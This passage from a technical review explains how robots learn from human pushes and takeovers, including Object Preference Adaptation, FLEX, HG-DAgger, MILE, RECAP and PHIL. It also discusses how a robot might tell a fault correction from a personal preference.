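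A single push is enough because the network's weights are frozen. If the robot could change the whole network, many different changes would fit the same push, and many of those would spoil its behaviour around other objects. Because it adjusts only the preference values, it can learn that this laptop repels the arm without relearning what repulsion is. The values are continuous, so the robot can also learn rotations that never appeared in its training.

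### Why only the ends of the push matter

Shek and colleagues assume that people care about where a push leaves the robot, not the path it takes to get there. They also draw on Spencer and co-authors' argument that a person who steps in is moving the robot from bad behaviour to good, so the robot should not copy the motion in between.

The robot therefore keeps only the first and last poses of the push and draws a straight line between them. It runs its policy forward in simulation from the first pose and compares the result with that line. For position, the loss at each step is

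$$L_P=1-\langle v^*,\hat v\rangle$$

where $v^*$ is the direction of the line and $\hat v$ is the direction the policy chose. The loss is 0 when the two agree, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Because the simulated robot continues from wherever its last step took it, an early mistake also affects the later steps.

This suits corrections made in a hurry. If someone swings a tipping mug past their chest before holding it level beside the laptop, the robot ignores the swing and learns from where the mug ended up.

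The assumption fails when the person cares about the route the arm takes, not just where it ends up. Suppose the person guides the arm around the laptop and lets go on the far side. The straight line from the start of that motion to its end runs over the laptop, so the robot learns from the path the person was trying to prevent. To teach it to avoid the laptop, the person would have to let go while the arm was still off to one side. Likewise, the factory operator who wants parts scanned would have to let go at the scanner, because a single guided motion from the printer to the bin ends at the bin.

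### Showing cans to an inspector

The main test used a real robot arm that carried cans from one place to another. The robot had to learn to bring each can close to a human inspector on the way and turn it to a particular orientation relative to that person. Shek and colleagues taught the robot in one scene and tested it in that scene and five new ones.

They compared their method with feature traces, the unified method and two versions of the 2017 weight update. One version had exactly the two features the task required, while the other had to select the right ones from 180 candidate rotations and the distances to the inspector and five irrelevant objects.

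| Method | Pushes | Teaching scene | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update, exactly the right features | 1 | Lowest error | Lowest error |
| Weight update, many candidate features | 1 | Close to the person, badly wrong orientation | Much the same |
| Object Preference Adaptation | 1 | Low error | Low error |
| Unified method | 10 | Low error | Clearly worse |
| Feature traces | 10 | High error | High error |

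Object Preference Adaptation did well after 1 second of computation. The unified method needed at least 30 seconds to match it, and its performance dropped in the new scenes, which suggests that it had learned the layout of the first scene. Mehta and Losey's own tests could have missed this weakness.

The poor result for feature traces is less informative because Shek and colleagues stopped the method's training after 120 seconds, the longest they thought reasonable for learning during a task, and it was still improving with more time. A person at home might be willing to wait five minutes for the robot to learn something it will use every day.

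When the designer has supplied the right features, adjusting their weights, as the winning baseline did, works better than newer methods. Object Preference Adaptation came close because its designers had supplied a policy trained to approach objects and match their orientations, which was almost as helpful. The inspection task required exactly those two abilities, so the method's advantage might disappear on a task that required others.

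The error measures recorded the closest the arm came to the inspector and the smallest error in the can's orientation, so a robot that reached the inspector and stayed there would have scored well without reaching its goal. The policy was occasionally drawn to the inspector and never reached the goal, because nothing in the network guarantees that the pull toward the goal will be stronger. The researchers added a separate planning step that forces the path to end at the goal while changing it as little as possible.

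Shek's thesis reports a similar problem in a study where ten students used keyboard keys to nudge a simulated arm. In one task, they taught it to carry fragile cups low over a table. They felt that the arm understood them better than one that resumed its course after each push, but two said it lingered near the table or ignored the goal.

In another task, the students turned a pan to the angle an inspector wanted, then rated how well the robot reproduced it. The median rating was 4 out of 5. Shek reports an average error of 0.26 out of a maximum of 1.57, or 16%, and concludes that the match was good. But that scale measures half the angle of rotation, so the pan was off by about 30 degrees on average. An inspector may accept that error, but a full mug tilted that far would spill.

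### What the robot has to know already

Object Preference Adaptation needs the goal and the identity, position and orientation of every object. In a demonstration on a real arm, Shek entered the positions of the obstacle and the pick-up points by hand, as well as the inspector's sitting and standing poses. The person also pressed the spacebar to put the arm in a mode where they could move it freely, so the robot never had to determine whether a contact was deliberate.

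The method can learn only preferences about objects, not about timing. The policy chooses the direction of each step, but the step length is fixed, so a push cannot teach the robot to slow down near a person. The robot can learn to take a part to the scanner but not to wait there for a few seconds. It also cannot learn preferences that involve two objects, such as avoiding an open cup only when it stands next to a laptop, because each object affects the robot separately.

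The policy does not take into account what the robot is holding, either, so the robot would treat a full mug and an empty one alike. In the demonstration, the person taught the arm to turn the barcodes on boxes towards them. When the robot moved on to cans, whose barcodes are in a different place, it held them the way it had held the boxes until the person corrected it again.

A new correction can also erase what the robot learned from earlier ones. When the person turned a box without moving it, nearly any value for attraction or repulsion could explain the push, so the robot often picked a new value at random and lost what it had learned about avoiding an obstacle. Shek added a rule that the robot may change its values only if doing so explains the push much better. The rule protects earlier lessons from unrelated pushes, but it would not help if a push meant to correct one preference happened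 to be well explained by a change in another.

Freezing the shared weights also restricts which faults a person can correct. Suppose the network makes the arm pass too close to every object. Pushing the arm away from the laptop would teach it to stay farther from the laptop, but the person would have to repeat the correction for the vase, the lamp and anything else on the table. The robot would store these corrections as separate preferences about individual objects, even though they all address one general fault.

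### Asking a language model for the missing feature

A person who pulls the arm away from the laptop may well say why, and newer methods use that explanation. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with spoken or written comments to adjust the weights. In one manipulation test, learning from pushes alone gave an average squared error of 0.102 in the weights, and adding language reduced it to 0.044. A version that updated the weights from language alone did about as well, at 0.043, but the language model's prompt included a description of the physical correction, so the result doesn't show that words could replace the push.

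Language models can also propose features that nobody programmed, whereas the robot that Merker and colleagues tested could ask only about features already on its list. With FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a language model edits the list itself. Someone types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and the model works through three steps:

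1. It checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it.
2. It infers a broader intention and rewrites features to fit, so that distance to the laptop may become distance to any electronic device.
3. It goes through the list and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

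The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, not from the typed correction, so a request to stay "even further" from the laptop doesn't directly change the weight.

The researchers tested the steps in seven small navigation problems on a grid, where a score of 1 meant ideal behaviour. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1. An earlier method that could only add features scored 1 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden one. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave erratic results, from 0.64 on the problem that only required a new feature to 0.99 on one that also required removing an old feature. All the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so rewriting the list at once might be more reliable with a newer model.

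In another study, 12 people each typed five corrections in a row for an arm carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX better at performing the task, understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended effects than the method that only adds features. They watched the motions in simulation because some competing methods moved the arm erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

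As in the study of feature traces, the researchers chose the preferences themselves, and they chose ones that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and a flame away from tissues. They acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, so the method is better suited to the unstated standards that most people would expect a robot to meet than to the habits of one household. For example, someone might want their mug right beside their laptop because they can't reach any further. If the language model takes this to mean that the mug should be near any electronic device, the robot may leave it next to a phone at the other end of the table.

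FLEX also relies on text descriptions of the objects' properties to decide which objects a broader feature should cover. In a real kitchen, a vision model or a person would have to supply those descriptions. If the robot mistook a closed laptop for a tray, it would still carry the coffee over the laptop.

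## Repairing a learned policy that makes mistakes

In the methods so far, the mug-carrying arm usually had something specific to adjust, such as the weight on tilt or a value for how to treat the laptop. Many newer robots instead use a neural network that learned, by imitating people, to turn camera images directly into movements. If such a robot tips the mug, it has no tilt weight to change, so a correction can help only as training data.

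### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy demonstrations. The network learns what people did in the situations they were in, and people who carry coffee keep the mug level, so the training data contain few tipping mugs. When the robot makes a small error and the mug tips by three degrees, the camera image differs slightly from the training images, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. The mug tips further, and soon the robot is in a state that no demonstration covered.

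In an invented example, a policy has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step and never recovers from its first one. It spends an average of about 4.9 steps in error over a 100-step task and 18.8 over a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples that time. A policy that recovered at once would average 0.1 and 0.2 steps. According to *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), this build-up of error is why the number of demonstrations that behaviour cloning needs can grow with the square of the task's length.

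An intervention solves the problem because it starts where the robot went wrong and shows how to recover. More demonstrations of flawless carrying don't solve it because, like the earlier ones, they contain no recoveries.

### Taking over remotely or by hand

In most of this work, people take over by remote control, using a joystick, a game controller, a virtual-reality controller or a SpaceMouse, which is a knob that moves and twists in every direction. The operator usually has to press or hold something to take control, so an accidental bump isn't mistaken for a correction, and the recording shows exactly when control switched between the operator and the robot.

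Remote control tends to leave out force, however. In three of the systems described below (MILE, RECAP and PHIL), the policy receives camera images and the arm's position but no measurement of contact force. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes other drawbacks. The operator needs a moment to adjust to delays and to their hand being in a different place from the robot. If the robot is pressing on something when the operator takes over, the force changes abruptly, and that jolt becomes part of the training data.

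A person guiding a robot by hand can feel what it is pressing against, but a recording of the robot's positions leaves out the force. If the person helps the arm push a heavy book upright, the robot may not push hard enough when it later repeats the same positions without help. Xu and colleagues therefore record contact force as well as motion.

### Adding interventions to the demonstrations

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), published by Ross and two co-authors in 2011, is the classic remedy for compounding errors. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels every state it visited with the right action, and the robot retrains on all the old and new data. After several rounds, the data cover the states that the robot's own mistakes lead to. The number of labels required grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

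Labelling every state is hard for the expert. The expert's suggestions also don't move the robot, so the expert can't feel their effect, and experts tend to respond late and then overcorrect. HG-DAgger, a 2019 version of DAgger by Kelly and co-authors, lets the expert take over at any time. It keeps only the parts of the run that the expert controlled and adds them to the demonstrations.

The method in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives more weight to data from human interventions. It relies on the observation that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as lining up a part with a hole, and hand back control once it is through. The interventions therefore show both where the difficult moments are and how to get past them.

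A robot that learns only from the person's part of the run may not learn to avoid the mistakes that made the person step in. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision problem in which a robot can go left or right at the start. Going left always leads somewhere bad, where the expert takes over and shows what to do next. The robot can learn to copy that rescue perfectly and still go left every time, because the data only covers what to do after the expert takes over.

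### What the moment of takeover implies

Spencer and colleagues' answer is to learn from the robot's part of the run too. They assume that the expert tolerates anything "good enough" and takes over as soon as the robot stops being so. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, gives each action in each state a cost $Q(s,a)$ and sets a threshold $B$. It then divides a run into three parts:

$$Q(s,a)\le B\ \text{(left alone)},\qquad Q(s,a)>B\ \text{(just before takeover)},\qquad Q(s,a_h)<Q(s,a')\ \text{(during takeover)}$$

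In the last condition, $a_h$ is what the expert did and $a'$ is any other action. The designer has to decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. For a one-tenth-scale model car, the researchers marked the last 15, which covered about three metres.

On the real car, the expert supplied 311 samples before the robot could reliably take a sharp right turn without a collision. A version that learned only from the takeovers needed 223, but it weaved down the corridor because most of its data were abrupt corrections, and its steering was about 60% jerkier. A policy trained by behaviour cloning still crashed after 24 full demonstrations. An earlier paper, *Learning from Interventions* (2020), reported that the human effort was about a minute of driving.

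The expert in these tests had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible. In a separate driving game, the researchers used a simulated expert that often scored similar-looking situations very differently, and learning stalled well short of good driving. They left differences between experts to future work. This is a serious gap for a robot that many people share, because two consistent people with different tastes can look like one inconsistent expert.

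Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the fixed threshold with a model of why someone takes over. A person is more likely to step in when a robot is heading for a glass jar than for a plastic one, because more is at stake. They are also more likely to do so if they expect the robot to hit it. In the model, the probability of an intervention is

$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s,a_h)=\Theta\Big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-c\Big)$$

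$Q$ is a value, so higher is better, and $\Theta$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The policy $\hat\pi$ is what the person thinks the robot will do, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. If the person's own action is worth 3, the action they expect from the robot is worth 1 and the effort is 1, the probability of a takeover is 84%. If the jar is plastic and the person's action is worth only 1.5, the probability falls to 31%.

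The robot isn't given the values or the person's expectations, so it trains one network to act as the person would and another to predict what the person expects. It adjusts both networks until they explain when people did and didn't step in. When nobody steps in, that suggests the robot's action was nearly as good as the person's would have been.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested this on a real arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole. The initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't do the task. A person then corrected it by taking over with a game controller during four rounds of three runs each. Afterward it succeeded 80% of the time, while the competing imitation methods improved little. In a study with 10 people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

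The model considers only the current state, and it assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. It also explains every takeover by a difference in value. Someone who saves a jar and someone who simply likes jars kept on the other shelf differ only in the size of that difference. (As the shape-sorting study showed, people also correct robots that were about to succeed.)

### Combining interventions with rewards

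A robot that only imitates has little chance of becoming faster or more reliable than its teachers. In reinforcement learning, the robot practises, receives a reward for good results and learns which actions led to them. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines this practice with human help. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes HIL-SERL as storing demonstrations and interventions in replay buffers, which hold past experience that the robot reuses as it learns. A clumsy intervention does less harm than in pure imitation because the reward separately measures what worked.

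*ReF-HIL* presents a newer method of this type. In its tests, each of five real tasks began with 20 successful demonstrations, and people then corrected the arm with a SpaceMouse while it practiced. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) objects that such systems have to learn a whole task by reinforcement learning and don't explicitly account for changes in how a scene looks. The second limitation matters when a robot moves from the laboratory to someone's kitchen, where the scene looks different.

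In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In their method, RECAP, the model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. It then attempts a particular task, sometimes with an expert who can take over by remote control, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded.

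A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. With a reward of −1 for each step, the robot can calculate how much a stretch of $N$ steps helped, known as its advantage:

$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

$V(o_t)$ is the predicted value of what the robot observes at step $t$. If the prediction is 40 more steps and, 10 steps later, it is 25, the advantage is $-10-25+40 = 5$, meaning the robot is five steps ahead of schedule. The method labels each action in the training data positive if its advantage exceeds a set threshold and negative otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds of action, and at run time the robot uses it to generate actions of the positive kind.

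Human corrections are an exception, because RECAP labels all of them positive. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. The label can override the robot's own estimate. Suppose a person steers the arm on a detour and, after 10 steps, the robot still expects to need 38 more. The advantage is −8, but RECAP still labels the correction positive. That label makes sense if the detour saved a falling cup, since rescues take time. If the person just likes the longer route, the robot learns their preference as if it were an improvement.

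RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour when the robots folded varied laundry or made espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains came from practice and corrections together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. The researchers expect corrections to fix large mistakes but not subtler problems such as speed, partly because taking over disrupts the task and even experts intervene inconsistently.

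### Adding a small correction to a fixed policy

In Xu and colleagues' method, a person holds a handle near the robot's gripper and pushes while the policy keeps running, so they can feel where the policy is driving the arm and change its motion slightly. The arm has a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a 10-newton push moves it about a centimetre. A key on the handle marks when each correction starts and ends, and a sensor records the contact force.

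The researchers leave the original policy unchanged and train a small second network, the residual policy, to add to its movements. The residual policy runs 50 times a second and also receives the force readings. It outputs a change in position and a target force. To teach it when to do nothing, they also train it on the uncorrected stretches, labeled as needing no change.

The robot had to flip books upright on a shelf and stretch a belt over two pulleys. For each task, the original policy learned from 150 demonstrations, and people then corrected the robot during 50 runs. The researchers tested each version 20 times per task.

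| Version | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| Residual policy with force, gentle pushes | 100% | 70% |
| Residual policy with force, full takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| Retraining on all data (average over types of correction) | 38% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections only (average over types of correction) | 10% | 5% |

When the researchers retrained the whole policy, adding 50 new runs to the 150 old ones made little difference. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone made the policy erratic. Force was also important. In the book task, the best version without it did 45 percentage points worse, mainly because the robot didn't push hard enough at the end to make the books stand.

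The two best results come from slightly different designs, though. Only one design gave the small network the original policy's intended movement as an input. That design succeeded on 100% of the book trials but only 25% of the belt trials, while the other succeeded on 75% and 70%. The researchers reported the better design for each task, so someone with a new task would have to try both.

When the researchers retrained the small network more often, after every few runs, people had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy always failed at the task with the books. The method needs an original policy that already succeeds at least 10 to 20% of the time.

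### Showing the plan before the robot moves

All these methods wait until the robot does something the person dislikes, or seems about to. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), which displays the robot's plan in advance. The person wears a headset that draws the gripper's next 1.5 seconds of motion in the real workspace, and takes over by remote control if the plan looks wrong.

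During the takeover, the policy keeps producing a new plan every half second without carrying it out. Each plan starts from the arm's actual position at that moment, so PHIL can pair it with what actually happened over the next 1.5 seconds. If the person stays in control for two seconds, the robot might produce four plans. PHIL treats the first three as rejected and the last as accepted, because the person let go after seeing it.

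With $A^-$ as the rejected plan and $A^+$ as the motion that replaced it, the robot minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\big[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)\big]\Big)$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the policy reproduces a motion, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\kappa$ sets how sharply to separate the two. The policy thus becomes more likely to produce the correction and less likely to produce the rejected plan. The original demonstrations stay in the training data so that it doesn't forget them.

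PHIL and HG-DAgger both started from a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise. With only five runs of corrections per condition, PHIL's average success rate was 70.3%, against 44.0% for HG-DAgger. When they started from a vision-language-action model instead, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. Only PHIL used the headset in these comparisons, so the researchers also tested the preview and the training method separately. This table gives the success rates, from 25 attempts each, for the diffusion policy with the fewest demonstrations.

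| Training and corrections | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Lemon in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, no preview | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| HG-DAgger, preview | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| HG-DAgger, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| PHIL, no preview | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| PHIL, preview | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| PHIL, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

The preview greatly improved PHIL's success rate but barely changed HG-DAgger's. The results with mixed data are more worrying, because people at home would probably produce such data by catching some mistakes early and others late. When only two of the five runs used the preview, PHIL's average fell from its best of 54% to 12%, while HG-DAgger's rose to 52%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value of mixing depends on the training method.

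The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. Policies trained on late corrections had learned to "recover" when nothing was wrong. Across 120 successful runs with HG-DAgger, the researchers counted 214 needless recoveries after training without the preview and 21 after training with it.

An early correction also leaves less evidence of what was wrong. If the person takes over before the mug tips, the data contain the robot's plan and the person's different motion, but no spill. The plan might have failed, or the person might simply have wanted something else.

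### One person's habit in everyone's data

Suppose a company has sold the coffee robot to 1,000 homes and retrains one shared policy on every intervention. The original data contain 60 deliveries in which the mug ends up 20 centimetres to the right of the laptop's centre, just beyond its edge. On 36 mornings, a left-handed customer takes over and puts the mug 20 centimetres to the left of centre. Either place meets the standard, so she is expressing a new preference. The right-handed customers have no reason to intervene, so they add nothing to the data.

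If the new policy predicts the single position that best fits all 96 examples, it will predict their average, 5 centimetres to the right of centre, and the robot will put the coffee on the keyboard. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their small network, which predicts one motion and may struggle when several different ones would be good. A diffusion policy could keep both options, but if it reproduced the proportions in the data, it would put the mug on the left in three out of eight deliveries, regardless of who lived there. Giving interventions double weight would give the left-handed customer's preference the majority of the weight.

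Her takeovers would affect the methods in different ways:

| Method | What it labels | What it would learn from her |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Which part the person controlled | To copy the move to the left |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Good enough, bad or takeover | That approaching the right side is bad |
| MILE | Whether the person took over | That left is worth more than right |
| RECAP | Whether the run succeeded, and whether each action helped | That moving left is an improvement |
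| Compliant Residual DAgger | When each correction starts and ends | To shift the original motion to the left |
| PHIL | Rejected plan or executed motion | To favour left over right |

Methods that also learn from what the person rejected could do more damage here. HG-DAgger would add the left side as an example to copy, but Expert Intervention Learning and PHIL would also treat the right side as a mistake. Right-handed customers would then start correcting a robot that had suited them before.

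These studies report no such failure, but they were not set up to find one. The researchers chose tasks where people agree on what counts as success, and mostly relied on experts or a few operators. None of the six methods labels an intervention as repairing a fault or expressing a preference, and *ReF-HIL*'s description of HIL-SERL mentions no such label. Applying a lesson only for the person who taught it would limit the damage, but these datasets would first have to record who that person was and why they stepped in.

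RECAP's record of success comes closest to a written standard, though it applies to a whole run and not to an intervention. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar faced up. The researchers used this rule to check whether training could stop the robot from folding shirts with the collar down. Under this rule, a collar that faces down is a fault, even though neither way of folding damages the shirt. A customer who prefers the collar down will therefore be correcting a robot that works as specified.

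## Telling a fault from a new preference when a push fits both

A robot is lowering a mug to the right of a customer's laptop when she catches its arm and guides the mug to the left. She may be expressing a new preference because she is left-handed, or she may be correcting a fault because she saw a pen that would have tipped the mug over as it landed. Her push could have the same force, direction and end point either way.

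Nobody appears to have published and tested a method for telling a fault from a new preference when a push fits both. In their 2026 paper on timing, Wang and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied what a robot can learn from a correction after it happens, and have paid less attention to why the person stepped in. Bobu and colleagues used situational confidence to judge whether a robot should learn from a push, but this would not help if the robot's features explained both of the customer's possible reasons. Korkmaz and Bıyık predict when someone will intervene, but they scored their model only on whether an intervention occurred. The procedure below therefore combines cues from studies that had other aims, and nobody has tested it on a robot.

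### What each cue is worth

The most direct cue is whether the task would have failed without the push. The robot can check this afterwards by simulating the plan it was following. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robots, treats a preference as a choice among motions that all complete the task. In one example, the robot has to put a mug on a table for someone who likes to protect table surfaces, so it should choose a coaster. Putting the mug on the bare table would still complete the task, so a push towards the coaster would express a preference.

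This cue depends on how well the robot's test detects failure. A test that checks only whether the mug reached the table will miss coffee spilled on the way. The simulation can also repeat the robot's error. If the robot never detected the liquid, the simulation won't show a spill.

People may also push a robot because they wrongly expect it to fail. In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, the published rates imply that about 1 in 4 corrections to the better robot interrupted a placement that would have succeeded. (If the paper swapped the labels of its two groups, as its other figures suggest, the share is nearer 1 in 16.) The researchers had assigned the goals and promised more money for more successes, so these people probably didn't want a different outcome. If the robot would have failed, a fault is the likely explanation, but if it would have succeeded, the person may have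 had a preference or misjudged the robot.

The robot's uncertainty just before the push is a second possible cue. One way to measure it is to train several networks and check how much their outputs differ. High uncertainty often means the situation is unfamiliar, and robots make more mistakes in unfamiliar situations. But a robot may also be uncertain because both sides of the laptop are equally good, in which case a push to one side looks more like a preference. A robot with a faulty wrist sensor can also make mistakes when its uncertainty is low. Until someone measures how well uncertainty separates faults from new preferences, it deserves little weight.

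It also matters who repeats a correction. If one customer keeps moving the mug to the left and nobody else does, she probably has a preference, though she may instead be avoiding a pen that only her table has. If many people in different homes make the same correction, it is more likely that the robots share a fault.

Counting people works only if their corrections are separate evidence. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied simulated robots that several scripted users corrected in turn. Some users took over completely, while others only nudged the robot, so that the recorded action was a mixture:

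$$a=(1-s)\,a_{robot}+s\,a_{person}$$

Suppose one customer has taught the robot to put the mug 20 centimetres left of centre, but her housemate wants it in the centre. He nudges the arm with strength $s = 0.3$, and the mug lands 14 centimetres to the left. The robot should look at the change he made, which was 6 centimetres to the right. If it looked only at where the mug ended up, it would conclude that both people want it on the left.

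Pathak and Krishna measured this effect by removing one user's corrections, retraining the robot on the rest, and checking how far it was from a robot that user had never corrected. They repeated this in a control where everyone corrected the original robot, so no one's corrections could reflect what others had taught. For nudges with a strength between 0.1 and 0.6, this gap was clearly larger in the normal set-up than in the control, but at 0.8 and above the difference was not significant. Full takeovers are therefore better evidence than light nudges that several people independently want the same thing. Recording only the change each person made solves part of the problem, but earlier users also affect which situations later users get to correct.

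Timing is harder to use. No study has tested whether people correct preferences early, when they see where the arm is going, and faults late, when something starts to go wrong. In the shape-sorting study, the timing of corrections varied with how good the robot was, even though the task was the same.

Timing may be more useful for finding what prompted the push. Wang and Fitzgerald compared learning from every pair of moments before an intervention with learning only from neighbouring moments. For the version that assumed a steady decline, using all pairs made the goal error about a third larger. They suggest that a push is stronger evidence about a local change than about the whole path before it. If the mug began to tip half a second before the customer reached for the arm, the robot should first consider whether the tipping prompted the push.

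### Combining the cues

Suppose the robot was unusually uncertain before the customer moved the mug, and she has made the same correction several times on deliveries that would otherwise have succeeded. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | If she is correcting a fault | If she has a new preference |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before looking at the cues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High uncertainty before the push | 0.6 | 0.2 |
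| Repetition by one person on otherwise successful runs | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Dividing each product by their sum gives the probability of each reading:

$$P(\text{fault})=\frac{0.03}{0.03+0.05}=0.375,\qquad P(\text{preference})=0.625$$

If a wrong lesson has a penalty of 10 and a question has a penalty of 1, the robot should ask what the push meant, even though a new preference is more likely. Storing a preference would have an expected penalty of 0.375 × 10, or 3.75, and treating the push as a fault would have an expected penalty of 6.25. With these penalties, the robot should ask whenever the less likely reading has a probability above 10%.

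The answer doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. If people gave the wrong answer one time in five, the expected loss from asking would be 3 (1 for the question and 2 for wrong answers), which is still less than 3.75.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the cues are independent once the role of the push is fixed. If the customer had a preference, for example, the robot would be just as likely to be uncertain whether or not she had repeated the correction. That may be false if the robot retrained on her earlier corrections, because it would have examples on both sides of the laptop, which could have made it uncertain. Her repeated corrections would then have caused the uncertainty, and counting it as evidence of a fault would be a mistake.

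The conclusion also depends on the other numbers, as these variations show:

| Change to the example | Probability of a fault | Expected cost of storing a preference | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 3.75 | Yes |
| High uncertainty is equally likely for both roles | 16.7% | 1.67 | Yes |
| Only 1 in 10 such pushes corrects a fault | 6.3% | 0.63 | No |
| 1 in 10, and missing a fault costs 30 | 6.3% | 1.88 | Yes |

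A developer could estimate these probabilities from recorded pushes, but someone would first have to find out why people made them. How much harm each mistake does is a matter of judgement. A wrong lesson is harmful when the same movement would be wrong next time. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a jammed connector. If high resistance justified an adjustment, the robot should not reuse it when the real problem is misalignment. Likewise, moving the mug to the left because of a pen makes sense only while the pen is there.

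The example doesn't cover accidental contact, or pushes that correct a fault and express a preference at the same time. A working system would need to cover both.

### Interpreting linked pushes together

The person's next push may be the easiest additional evidence to get. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) considers two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards the wrong place on a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm the right way squeezes or stretches the bag, and moving the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will conclude that the person doesn't care about the bag.

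The researchers score the whole sequence of $K$ pushes under each candidate objective $\theta$:

$$D(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho^{K-k}R(\xi_H^k;\theta)-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|u_H^k\|^2,\qquad P(\text{pushes}\mid\theta)\approx e^{D(\theta)-D^*(\theta)}$$

The path after push $k$ is $\xi_H^k$, and $\rho$ gives earlier paths less weight. As before, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on effort. $D^*$ is the best score that any sequence of $K$ pushes could achieve under that objective. Finding $D^*$ is slow because the computer has to search over both when and how to push, so the researchers calculate it in advance for each candidate.

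In an invented example, two pushes score 4 under an objective that protects the bag, where the best possible score is 4.5. Under an objective that ignores the bag, they score 5, but the best possible score is 8, because a person who didn't care about the bag could have used both pushes to reach the goal. The likelihoods are $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-3}$, or about 0.61 and 0.05. The pushes therefore favour the objective that protects the bag, even though their raw score under it is lower.

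Nine people tested this on two real arms, with five runs each. The researchers told them which objective to teach, and the robot had to pick it out of three.

| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Correct objective |
|---|---|
| As a linked sequence | 82% |
| Separately | 31% |
| From the final path only | 53% |

Interpreting the pushes separately was no better than guessing, which would have been right 33% of the time. In an online test, 15 people used arrow keys to steer simulated robots. The final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections when there was one robot, but much less so when there were two, because people couldn't fully correct both.

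Interpreting linked pushes together can also prevent false reports of faults. If someone pulls the mug around the laptop, accidentally tips it and then levels it, a robot that considers only the second push may conclude that it was carrying the mug badly. The full sequence shows that the person caused the tilt. Providing this evidence takes no extra effort from the person. However, Li and colleagues tested only whether the robot could identify an objective, not whether it could tell a fault from a preference. A real customer could also want something that isn't among the candidate objectives.

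### Moving the objects instead of the arm

More pushes won't help if they are all ambiguous in the same way, as when a cup stands right beside the laptop. FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), which Ngui and colleagues introduced in October 2026, lets the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

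Their relational model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. It also includes the properties of whatever the robot is carrying. A small network gives each object $o$ a score $g_o$, and the model combines the scores:

$$\tau\log\sum_o e^{g_o/\tau}$$

The result is close to the highest individual score. With $\tau$ at 0.5, as in the experiments, scores of 2 for the laptop and 0 for the cup combine to about 2.01. A final step converts the combined score to a feature value between 0 and 1. Because the model uses relative positions, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the right changes its description in the same way as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the left, so the model can learn from either kind of correction.

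In the test with a cup beside the laptop, only this model came close to identifying the laptop, and it did so only from scene edits. Two other models, which inferred on their own how objects were related, marked too wide an area. But they did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, and they made almost no error when the cup was closed.

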